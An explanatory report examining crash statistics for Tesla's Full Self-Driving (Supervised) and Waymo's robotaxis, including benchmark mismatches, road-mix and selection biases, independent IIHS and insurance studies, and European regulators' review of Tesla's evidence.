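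In the Tesla rows, a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat belt tensioner. The cars report these collisions automatically. A collision counts towards FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault. The third row covers mainly early Model S and Model X cars built before Tesla offered active safety features, which include automatic emergency braking and lane departure avoidance.

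The last row comes from government data. Tesla says on its website that it divides the total mileage of all US vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes covered by NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, which samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Because Tesla counts vehicles rather than crashes, it avoids the unit mistake that spoiled several earlier studies.

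Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and for other roads, although the government data have no matching split. It calculates how much more often its own manually driven cars crash off the highway than on it, and applies the same ratio to the national figure. These averages therefore contain no independent information about how other Americans drive on each kind of road. Tesla estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way.

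The size of Tesla's safety claim has changed several times. In July 2025, its finance chief said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. That figure also covered Autopilot, an older and simpler system that Tesla intended for highways, where crashes are rare. Tesla removed Autopilot from the figure in November 2025, and the claim became seven times. The early 2026 figures imply eight, and by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of the company.

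### Airbags against tow trucks

The biggest flaw in the US comparison is that Tesla's count and the national count cover different crashes. Tesla usually doesn't count a crash as a major collision if the car is towed but its airbags didn't deploy, while the national count includes such crashes for other cars. For a May 2026 Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national figure. Tesla's tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold. Two other traffic safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed.

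Tesla defends the towed-vehicle database as the closest match available, since nearly 72% of the crashes in NHTSA's broader sample of police reports only damaged property. But the towed-vehicle database also records whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used only the crashes in which they did. Tesla didn't respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

If the same factor of three applies to the early 2026 figures, the average US vehicle has an airbag crash about every 2 million miles, and FSD's advantage falls from eight times to 2.7 times. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features, at 2.2 million miles per crash, would be only slightly better than the average vehicle. The early Teslas that Tesla uses to represent ordinary old cars would be a poor stand-in, because at 855,000 miles per crash they would crash more than twice as often as the average vehicle. The factor is approximate,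 because Benedetti calculated it for the older claim that included Autopilot.

The mismatch also affects Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, equal to nearly nine in ten US road deaths in 2025. According to Reuters, the estimate assumes that FSD-equipped Teslas replace every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and are at least seven times safer than the vehicles they replace. The sevenfold figure comes from crashes that are mostly far less severe than fatal ones, and Tesla publishes no death rate for FSD. Tesla says it can't tell from the cars' automatic reports whether anyone died. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, answers that the company must report deaths to NHTSA and could check its own insurance claims.

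### New cars against an old fleet

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so the US crash average includes millions of cars without automatic braking. Koopman says comparing Tesla with that average is like praising a high school because its recent graduates run faster than the general population, including people in nursing homes.

The objection is right, but it probably matters less than the one about airbags. The insurance comparison by Waymo and Swiss Re implied that claims for the newest cars and the average car differ by at most about 20%. Allowing for a gap that large would lower FSD's corrected advantage from 2.7 times to about 2.2.

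Tesla responds by pointing to the comparison with its own manually driven cars, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid. This comparison addresses much of the problem and leaves Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with a 2.4-fold advantage.

### Five seconds, and crashes that never reach Tesla

Tesla's five-second window is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's reporting order. Tesla says the window allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that drivers faced with an unexpected danger can take much longer, so Tesla may count a crash that began with an FSD mistake as manual driving.

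The shorter window can't explain the whole gap between FSD and manual driving. For the two crash rates to be equal, about 1,050 of the 16,000 collisions counted as manual would have to be counted under FSD instead. That would mean more major collisions happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD switched off than while it was on and in the first five seconds afterwards combined.

Reports to NHTSA, which use the 30-second window, offer a rough check on Tesla's figure. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. Early in the year, Tesla owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD, which would come to at least 5.5 billion miles over those nine months. That is one airbag crash per 5.7 million miles, about the same as Tesla's own figure. The count may include Autopilot crashes, some reports arrive late, and some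 of the miles were outside the US. But the comparison gives no sign that the five-second rule leaves out a large number of crashes.

Some crashes may be missing from both sources. A crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. In the letter published by Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out that Tesla admits in its safety report that damage and poor phone coverage can prevent its cars from reporting. They asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the effect.

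Lost data makes every Tesla look safer relative to the US average, which is based on police reports. It inflates FSD's advantage over manual driving only if data is lost for a larger share of FSD crashes than manual ones. If Tesla missed 10% of major collisions under FSD and 2% of those under manual driving, the advantage would fall from 2.4 times to 2.2. The distortion could be much larger for deaths, because the worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment that reports them.

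### The comparison within Tesla's own fleet

Tesla published a stronger analysis to support its application for approval in Europe. *Article 39*, named after the EU rule that allows exemptions for new technology, compares cars on the same class of road, and both groups have active safety features. The collision data below cover North America from January to October 2025.

| Road class | FSD: major collisions and miles | Manual: major collisions and miles | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
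|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 in 1,206 million | 2,430 in 11,409 million | 0.55 | 0.46 to 0.66 |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 29 in 201 million | 1,153 in 2,511 million | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Urban collectors (busier town streets) | 162 in 423 million | 6,275 in 8,258 million | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.59 |
| Local access roads | 49 in 82 million | 2,810 in 2,812 million | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.79 |

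FSD's rate of major collisions was 45% lower on highways, 69% lower on arterials, 50% lower on urban collectors and 40% lower on local roads. The uncertainty interval for each rate ratio is well below 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Minor collisions, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) but no restraint deploys, were 48 to 59% less frequent.

FSD mileage in October 2025 was about 19% higher than the monthly average for the third quarter. The file's quarterly tables show a fall from 704 million miles in the third quarter to 279 million in the fourth, but the fourth-quarter figure covers only October because the data end that month.

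Tesla stopped there so that it could work with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, on a months-long audit. The audit checked which collisions counted as FSD collisions, removed duplicates and compared the counts with the cars' telemetry. Some researchers don't trust the company. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has studied Autopilot, told The Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to perform fairly well, but that he put "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past deceptions, according to the copy on The Verge Today. An audit like this addresses part of that concern, but it can't find crashes that never reached Tesla's servers.

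The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, while the manual group also includes older cars. Some of the gap may therefore come from the cars being newer, or from the kind of owner who buys a newer car and pays for FSD.

Tesla says that FSD is also improving. Its major collision rate fell by about 40% on each of the three kinds of non-highway road between 2024 and 2025, though only the fall on urban collectors was statistically significant. On highways the rate rose by 17%, from 0.101 to 0.118 per million miles, which could easily be chance because the 2024 figure is based on only 29 collisions. The rate on local roads also rose during 2025, from 0.24 in the first quarter to 1.16 in October, slightly above the manual rate that month. This is a reason to look at later data, but it isn't evidence that FSD got worse, because October had only 15 such collisions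 and the worst of 16 combinations of road and quarter would look bad by chance alone.

### How the mix of roads inflates the advantage

Highways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and they made up 63% of FSD miles in 2025 but only 46% of manual miles. A comparison of overall crash rates would therefore favor FSD even if the system had no effect on safety.

Manually driven Teslas had 0.213 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.754 on all other roads. Their overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by miles:

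0.46 × 0.213 + 0.54 × 0.754 ≈ 0.51

If the same people drove just as they do now but did 63% of their miles on highways, their rate would be

0.63 × 0.213 + 0.37 × 0.754 ≈ 0.41

That is 19% lower with no change in anyone's driving. Using all four classes of road lowers the adjusted rate further, to 0.39, because FSD drivers also spend less of their time on local streets, the most dangerous kind. FSD's rate was 0.20, which is 61% below the unadjusted manual rate of 0.51 but 49% below the adjusted one.

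The early 2026 figures have the same problem. If the mix of roads has changed little since 2025, adjusting for it reduces the advantage over manual driving from 2.4 times to about 1.9 times.

Changes in the mix of roads can also make FSD look worse over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's safety reports of November 2025 and October 2026, and that airbag crashes have grown faster than miles. At FSD's 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall rate by only about 7%, so it would not by itself explain a much larger rise.

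### Do drivers save the hard miles for themselves?

Even on the same class of road, driving with and without FSD may not be equally difficult. A driver may use FSD on a clear afternoon and switch it off in a snowstorm, a confusing construction zone or heavy sun glare. According to Reuters, research shows that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic. Tesla warns in its manual that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade FSD's performance, so careful owners have good reason to drive themselves in those conditions.

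Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or how complicated the situation was. It describes the results as associations rather than estimates of FSD's causal effect.

Suppose that 90% of miles on urban collectors are easy and have 0.4 major collisions per million miles, while the other 10% are hard and have 4. The average is 0.76, which is what Tesla recorded for manual driving. If FSD made no difference to safety but owners used it only on the easy miles, its rate would be 0.4, or 47% lower. Tesla reports a 50% reduction, so owners' choice of when to use FSD could explain almost all of it, but only if the hard miles were ten times as dangerous as the easy ones. If they were three times as dangerous, that choice would produce a reduction of only 17%.

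In the file, the number of major highway collisions in manually driven Teslas varied from day to day nearly four times as much as chance would produce. Some days are evidently much more dangerous than others, probably because of bad weather. Tesla doesn't say how much of FSD's mileage fell on those days.

Selection can also make FSD look more dangerous than it is. Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk people using it to get home, and tired drivers may rely on it more. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, and that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion. That is reasonable for the November 2025 report he reviewed. The later breakdown by road class is more informative, because FSD could be much more dangerous than manual driving and still produce those figures only if drivers very strongly preferred to use it on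 easy miles.

Tesla could test this better than any outsider. It could compare trips by the same car on the same stretch of road, as General Motors did for Super Cruise. Or it could give a randomly chosen group of owners free access to FSD and compare all their crashes, whether or not the system was on, with those of owners who didn't get it. The second design would remove the selection problem.

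### Emergency braking and other stand-ins for crashes

Tesla's file also reports surrogate measures, which are stand-ins for crashes, such as hard braking. The most important is how often automatic emergency braking activates. Tesla argues that each activation is a near miss, so fewer activations mean less danger.

The file allows a test of that argument because it gives activations and crashes for the same miles.

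| Road class | Reduction in emergency braking with FSD | Reduction in major collisions with FSD | Activations per major collision, manual | Activations per major collision, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 73% | 45% | 557 | 263 |
| Arterials | 80% | 69% | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collectors | 81% | 50% | 304 | 115 |
| Local access roads | 84% | 40% | 344 | 94 |

With FSD on, emergency braking fell by more than crashes on every kind of road, and it fell most on local roads, where crashes fell least. Local roads had 344 activations per major collision with a human driving and 94 with FSD on. An activation therefore doesn't indicate the same amount of risk with and without FSD, and comparing activations overstates FSD's benefit.

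This probably happens because FSD and emergency braking rely on the same cameras. When FSD detects a stopped car, it brakes early, so emergency braking does not activate. When the cameras miss an object, both systems may fail to react, and the car crashes without emergency braking activating first.

Other measures are even weaker evidence about crashes. FSD had 83 to 95% fewer episodes of hard acceleration, but this is partly because people enjoy accelerating quickly in a Tesla. Drivers also honked less with FSD on, although FSD can't use the horn. The most dramatic result is for lane changes, with 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes on FSD against 528 in 106 million by hand, a 99% reduction. This comparison has the advantage of using the same kind of car in both groups, but it counts collisions per lane change, so a system that changes lanes more often than people do would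 look better even with the same number of collisions per mile.

Tesla's tests with trained drivers on European roads show more about how much FSD depends on supervision. The company made 611 drives on fixed routes through six cities and scored each traffic light, crossing or roundabout as a pass unless the driver had to intervene. FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests. But the 2,267 failures average nearly four per drive, on routes that take roughly an hour, although one intervention may have counted as a failure on more than one test. Traffic lights accounted for 846 of the failures. Tesla recorded no safety-critical events, which is a good result for a car supervised by an expert but isn't evidence of how safe the car would be without one.

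Tesla also stresses that its test drivers covered about 1 million miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD. Ordinary European Tesla drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 major or minor collisions over that distance, with a 31% chance of having none. The distance is therefore too short to show much.

### What European drivers' data add

FSD became available to European customers on April 10, 2026, when the Netherlands approved it. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval by mid-June. Tesla has since published several comparisons of FSD with manually driven Teslas in the same countries over the same period.

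| Data up to | FSD collisions and distance | Manual collisions and distance | Tesla's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 (Netherlands, highways only) | 0 in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km | 3.5 times fewer on all roads |
| July 26 (five countries) | 6 in 65.7 million km | 456 in 943.8 million km | 5.2 times fewer |
| August 24 (five countries) | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 times fewer |

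The first row comes from Tesla North's *Tesla’s Self-Driving Software Just Beat Human Drivers in the Netherlands* (2026), the second from Thai's *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (2026), and the third from Alvarez's *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (2026). Tesla's claim changes so much because FSD had so few collisions that six more in four weeks doubled the count. In July Tesla also claimed 8.5 times fewer collisions on highways, where FSD had none. A ratio based on zero collisions isn't meaningful, and 8.5 is roughly what Tesla would get by assuming one collision.

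The road mix makes FSD look better here too, since 64% of its distance was on highways, compared with 45% for manual driving. At manual rates on the same mix, FSD's 102 million km would have produced about 40 collisions. It had 12, which is 70% fewer. Adjusting for road mix lowers the ratio of manual to FSD collision rates from 4.1 to 3.4. Based on the 95% confidence interval for a count of 12, the reduction is between about 48% and 85%. This agrees with the North American result but has the same weakness, because European owners also choose when to switch FSD on.

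American results may not transfer to Europe. Tesla compared FSD in North America with people driving Teslas manually in Europe. The rates of major collisions were nearly identical on highways, at 0.118 and 0.117 per million miles, and the difference on local roads was too small to be significant. Human Tesla drivers had a 45% lower crash rate on highways in Europe than in North America, the same reduction Tesla attributes to FSD.

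### How regulators weighed the evidence

In the US, Tesla didn't need approval before selling FSD, and no regulator has publicly ruled on its safety statistics. When Reuters asked NHTSA about the statistics, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment and has taken no enforcement action.

European regulators had to decide whether FSD was at least as safe as the existing rules require. Tesla wanted exemptions from a United Nations regulation on driver assistance so that the car could begin manoeuvres by itself, stop reminding drivers to hold the wheel when a camera shows they are watching the road, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match traffic. According to Alvarez, the RDW reviewed 1.8 million km of data and more than 1,000 test runs. The RDW later said that Dutch customers had driven 24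 million km by mid-June "without relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas would have had about ten collisions over that distance on the same mix of roads. The statement would therefore be significant if "relevant incidents" included ordinary collisions, but the wording leaves this unclear.

Tesla also gave the sevenfold comparison with the average US driver to the Dutch and Swedish authorities. IBTimes UK's *Tesla's '7 Times Safer' FSD Claim Under Fire* describes documents that Reuters obtained. Researchers who reviewed them raised the same objections, that Tesla was comparing different kinds of crashes and vehicles.

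France rejected FSD in its current form in July 2026, citing its tendency to speed, and Sweden and Finland have also raised concerns. Tesla responded with a study of 708 moments when the car was above the speed limit it had detected. In 98% of the cases with fast-moving traffic, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, but it was still speeding. The study can't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla picked only moments when it was already doing so.

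Approval across the EU requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities based on a single country's decision. According to Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026), the committee had planned to vote on October 6 but held only a 25-minute discussion.

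Tesla has gained support since then. Germany's transport minister backed a fast approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*), and Tesla offered to change the product's name. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12 countries, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal. The committee may vote on December 15, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

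## Do Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers?

On the city streets where Waymo runs its service, its driverless cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and the gap is too wide for chance to explain. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. An independent IIHS study of an earlier, shorter period found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would have reported to the police. The reduction in any one city depends heavily on the benchmark. The data don't yet cover freeways and are too limited to show whether the cars reduce deaths.

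### Results by city

Waymo adjusts the human benchmarks below for the districts where its cars drive, and the injury benchmark also for unreported crashes.

| Area | Million driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% | 90% |
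| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% | 100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's injury rate doesn't vary much between cities, but human drivers' rate in San Francisco is more than three times their rate in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Measured against San Francisco's benchmark, Waymo's Los Angeles rate would be 87% lower.

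Some of that difference may come from how police record injuries. San Francisco's benchmark has 3.5 injury crashes for every airbag crash, while Los Angeles has 2.0 and Phoenix 1.5. Dense streets could explain part of this, since a car that knocks down a pedestrian rarely sets off an airbag. The airbag reductions fall in a narrower range, from 77 to 92%, and are probably better for comparing cities.

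The 100% figures mean Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in those cities. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, between three and four in Austin and two in Atlanta. The Los Angeles result is strong, but with only two crashes expected in Atlanta, having none there could easily be luck.

### Why intersection crashes fall by 96% and rear-end crashes by 48%

Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. The benchmark in this table is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

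| Crash type | Injury crashes, benchmark | Injury crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, benchmark | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles crossing or turning at an intersection | 404 | 15 (−96%) | 241 | 12 (−95%) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 (−48%) | 57 | 34 (−41%) |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 68 | 12 (−82%) | 23 | 3 (−87%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 (−97%) | 54 | 0 (−100%) |
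| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 (−59%) | 30 | 19 (not significant) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 (−93%) | – | – |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 (−86%) | – | – |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 (−82%) | – | – |

Waymo's cars avoided 841 injury crashes relative to the benchmark, 389 of them at intersections. In a typical intersection crash, one driver makes a mistake, such as running a red light or turning across traffic, and the other fails to avoid the crash. Human drivers are in each position about half the time. A car that never made such mistakes, but was no better than a person at avoiding other drivers' mistakes, would have about 50% fewer of these crashes. To have 96% fewer, Waymo's cars must also avoid roughly 93% of the crashes that other drivers start. That is plausible for a car that can sense every direction at once and keeps to the speed limit. It also roughly agrees with Waymo's simulations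 of fatal crashes, in which its software avoided 82% of those that someone else started.

This result has been stable over time. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million miles, also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval from 87 to 99%.

Rear-end crashes fall less because a car has little control over the driver behind it. In the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the two figures count equally and average to a reduction of about 65%.

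Waymo's 48% figure for injuries is weaker still. The human would have been in the front car in about half of the benchmark's 169 rear-end crashes, or about 85. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone, all 88 of their rear-end injury crashes were other drivers hitting them, close to the benchmark's 85. By this measure, people run into Waymo's cars about as often as they run into each other. An autonomous car could cause some of these crashes by stopping where the driver behind doesn't expect it. Waymo's count may also be inflated, because it includes any crash after which somebody alleges an injury, and sore necks are a common complaint after rear-end collisions.

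The airbags in Waymo's cars also opened less often, in 0.05 crashes per million miles against 1.06 for human drivers, a 95% reduction. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, only other vehicles' airbags opened, compared with about one in three for human drivers.

### How IIHS screened the crash reports

Teoh and colleagues read the robotaxi companies' crash reports themselves instead of relying on Waymo's analysis, and kept only the crashes that would have led an ordinary driver to call the police.

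| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records of automated vehicles in the federal file, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Unique incidents, after merging duplicate reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, or might have | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

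The incidents dropped at the third step included 88 on private property (such as hotel driveways), 107 in which a person was driving, and 76 that weren't really crashes (such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car). Some incidents fell into more than one group.

Next, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain usually didn't if the person left the scene. If two of the three researchers didn't agree on a case, all three discussed it.

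Judging which crashes were reportable is subjective, so they checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those they had rejected. The ordering is right, but 16% of the rejected cases could still add many crashes to the count. They rejected 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes. If 16% of those also belonged in the count, Waymo would have about 113 crashes instead of 64, and its rate would still be 44% below the human one. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 per million miles, higher than the police-reported human rate but lower than any of the estimates for all human contacts, reported or not.

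The human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes in the state databases of Arizona, California and Texas. It covers only the urban areas where Waymo operated and excludes interstates and freeways, which leaves about 900,000 crashed vehicles in 222 billion miles. The rate isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Since drivers often fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would report, the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's measured advantage too small.

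### The IIHS results, and why Austin and San Francisco look worse

The gap between Waymo's cars and human drivers differs a lot between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes and miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 in 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 25 in 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
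| Los Angeles | 6 in 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 2 in 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | No Waymo injuries |
| All | 64 in 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

The Austin figure, which IIHS gives as 4% in its news release, is based on too few crashes to be informative. Waymo had 2 crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.13 to 3.7, so Waymo's true rate there could have been far below the human rate or well above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin.

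San Francisco is a better test, with 25 crashes, but the human rate there is doubtful. Waymo drove almost entirely within the city, while the federal mileage data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. The human rate for that area is 2.40, less than half of the 5.86 that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for the city's surface streets in 2022. Waymo's rate of 1.56 is 35% lower than the urban area's rate and 73% lower than the rate for the city's surface streets.

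California's state records also lack many damage-only crashes, which makes the human rate too low. The injury comparison, which shows a 76% reduction, avoids most of this problem, though Waymo had only five injury crashes there. Official mileage for the San Francisco area rose 29% in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be a data error. With the 2023 mileage, Waymo's 2024 reduction would be 46% instead of 31%.

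### Why the two analyses agree on injuries

IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo reports 82%. The agreement is reassuring but partly a coincidence, because the two analyses count different things.

Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles in its own analysis and 0.28 in the IIHS study. Waymo counts every alleged injury, while IIHS left out minor complaints that people wouldn't have taken to the police. The human rates differ by almost the same factor, 3.77 against 1.49, because Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for unreported crashes and for the riskier districts where its cars drive. Waymo's analysis counts injuries broadly for both groups and the IIHS study counts them narrowly for both, so the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is similar in each.

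The two estimates agree less closely for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a larger injury reduction than IIHS (90% against 76%), mainly because its benchmark uses the city's streets and adjusts for location. Waymo reports smaller reductions than IIHS in Phoenix (71% against 81%) and Los Angeles (65% against 77%), because the adjustments raise the benchmark less there, while Waymo's broader definition of injury still raises its own count. IIHS counted only seven injury crashes in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles, so chance could also explain much of the gap.

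The periods differ too. More than four fifths of Waymo's miles came after the IIHS data end, and Phoenix's share of Waymo's miles has fallen from 56% to 34%. Teoh and colleagues also had seven Waymo crashes in which people may have been injured, with unknown severity. If all seven involved an injury, their estimated reduction would be 72%.

Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its earlier result of 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo's estimate has changed little as the fleet has grown. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, though Jang gives 80% for the same study. Kusano and colleagues also found 55% fewer police-reported crashes, a smaller reduction than IIHS found later. For minor contacts, only three of their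 six comparisons were statistically significant, and they advised caution because the human data are so poor.

### Insurance claims

Insurance data don't depend on police reports, so they provide a different check. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare its third-party liability claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury, with those of human drivers. Drivers who are hit from behind seldom face such claims, so counting them comes closer to counting the crashes a driver is responsible for.

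The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims and a 76% lower rate of property damage claims than for human drivers. The lack of injury claims over so few miles is weak evidence by itself, but the later study of 25.3 million miles found reductions of about 90% in both kinds of claim.

The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is the best available evidence against the objection that robotaxis look safer only because many people drive old cars.

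The claims studies also have weaknesses. They share several authors with Waymo's crash papers, so they aren't independent. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, the human benchmark matches Waymo's driving by postal area, which is coarser than matching by half-square-mile cells. Claims also depend on how people and lawyers behave. Waymo's cars record every crash from many angles, which could discourage weak claims, but having a rich company as the defendant could attract them. Nobody has measured either effect.

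### The argument that nobody knows yet

Zipper (2026) made the best-known case against these findings in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in Bloomberg in January. Zipper, a transport policy researcher at MIT, interviewed several academics who were unconvinced. Two weeks later, The Argument published a point-by-point rebuttal, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Its author disclosed that their spouse works for Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.

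Some of the disagreement is about what "robotaxis" means. The term includes companies that publish almost no mileage, and nobody knows whether their cars crash less often than human drivers. The Argument replies that cities are deciding whether to admit Waymo in particular, for which there is plenty of evidence.

Zipper stresses that Waymo controls the data and does most of the analysis. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, said that he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis and that researchers lack the raw data. Waymo answers that anyone can download its list of crashes, its mileage by small area and the benchmark data. Timothy Lee, whose publication Understanding AI regularly checks Waymo's crash reports and occasionally finds errors, told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing. But he thought the results would be more credible if outsiders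 had produced them.

IIHS did so six months later, which answers much of this objection. Its researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the descriptions of the crashes, and two of the three had written the RAVE checklist with Waymo employees. But false mileage alone could account for the whole 82% reduction only if Waymo had driven about 49 million miles instead of the 271 million it reported.

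Liu also wants controlled experiments, in which researchers choose the weather and road conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. Autoware showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human. The test can expose a bad system, but the researchers haven't published a result for Waymo.

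### Slow streets, changing software and average drivers

Liu told Zipper that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less, so comparing them with people who also use highways is unfair. But Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS benchmark both exclude freeways. Comparing Waymo with a national average for all roads would make it look worse, since city streets have more crashes per mile.

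The objection still has some merit, because Waymo's cars evidently spend more of their time on slow streets than people in the same urban area do. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and none happened where it was above 45 mph, compared with 20%. (The limit is unknown for 24% of the human crashes.) Slower streets tend to have milder crashes, so this could exaggerate the reduction in serious injuries. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans, which suggests that its cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. The results don't cover freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles for a comparison.

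Koopman argued that Waymo should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, because a bad one could make the old record irrelevant. This would be practical for injury crashes. Over about 17 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars drive in a month, human drivers would have roughly 64 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 11, so one month's data would be enough to tell whether the new version still had a large advantage. For deaths, any reset would mean waiting years for a useful result.

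The criticism that the average driver is too low a standard applies to the IIHS study as well as to Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer crashes than the average driver doesn't make a robotaxi "safe".

### Empty cars and remote staff

According to Zipper, about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Koopman reasons that a robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half averages 0.5 occupants, while a normal taxi with the same passengers averages 1.5 because it also has a driver. Robotaxis should therefore injure a third as many occupants even if they crash just as often.

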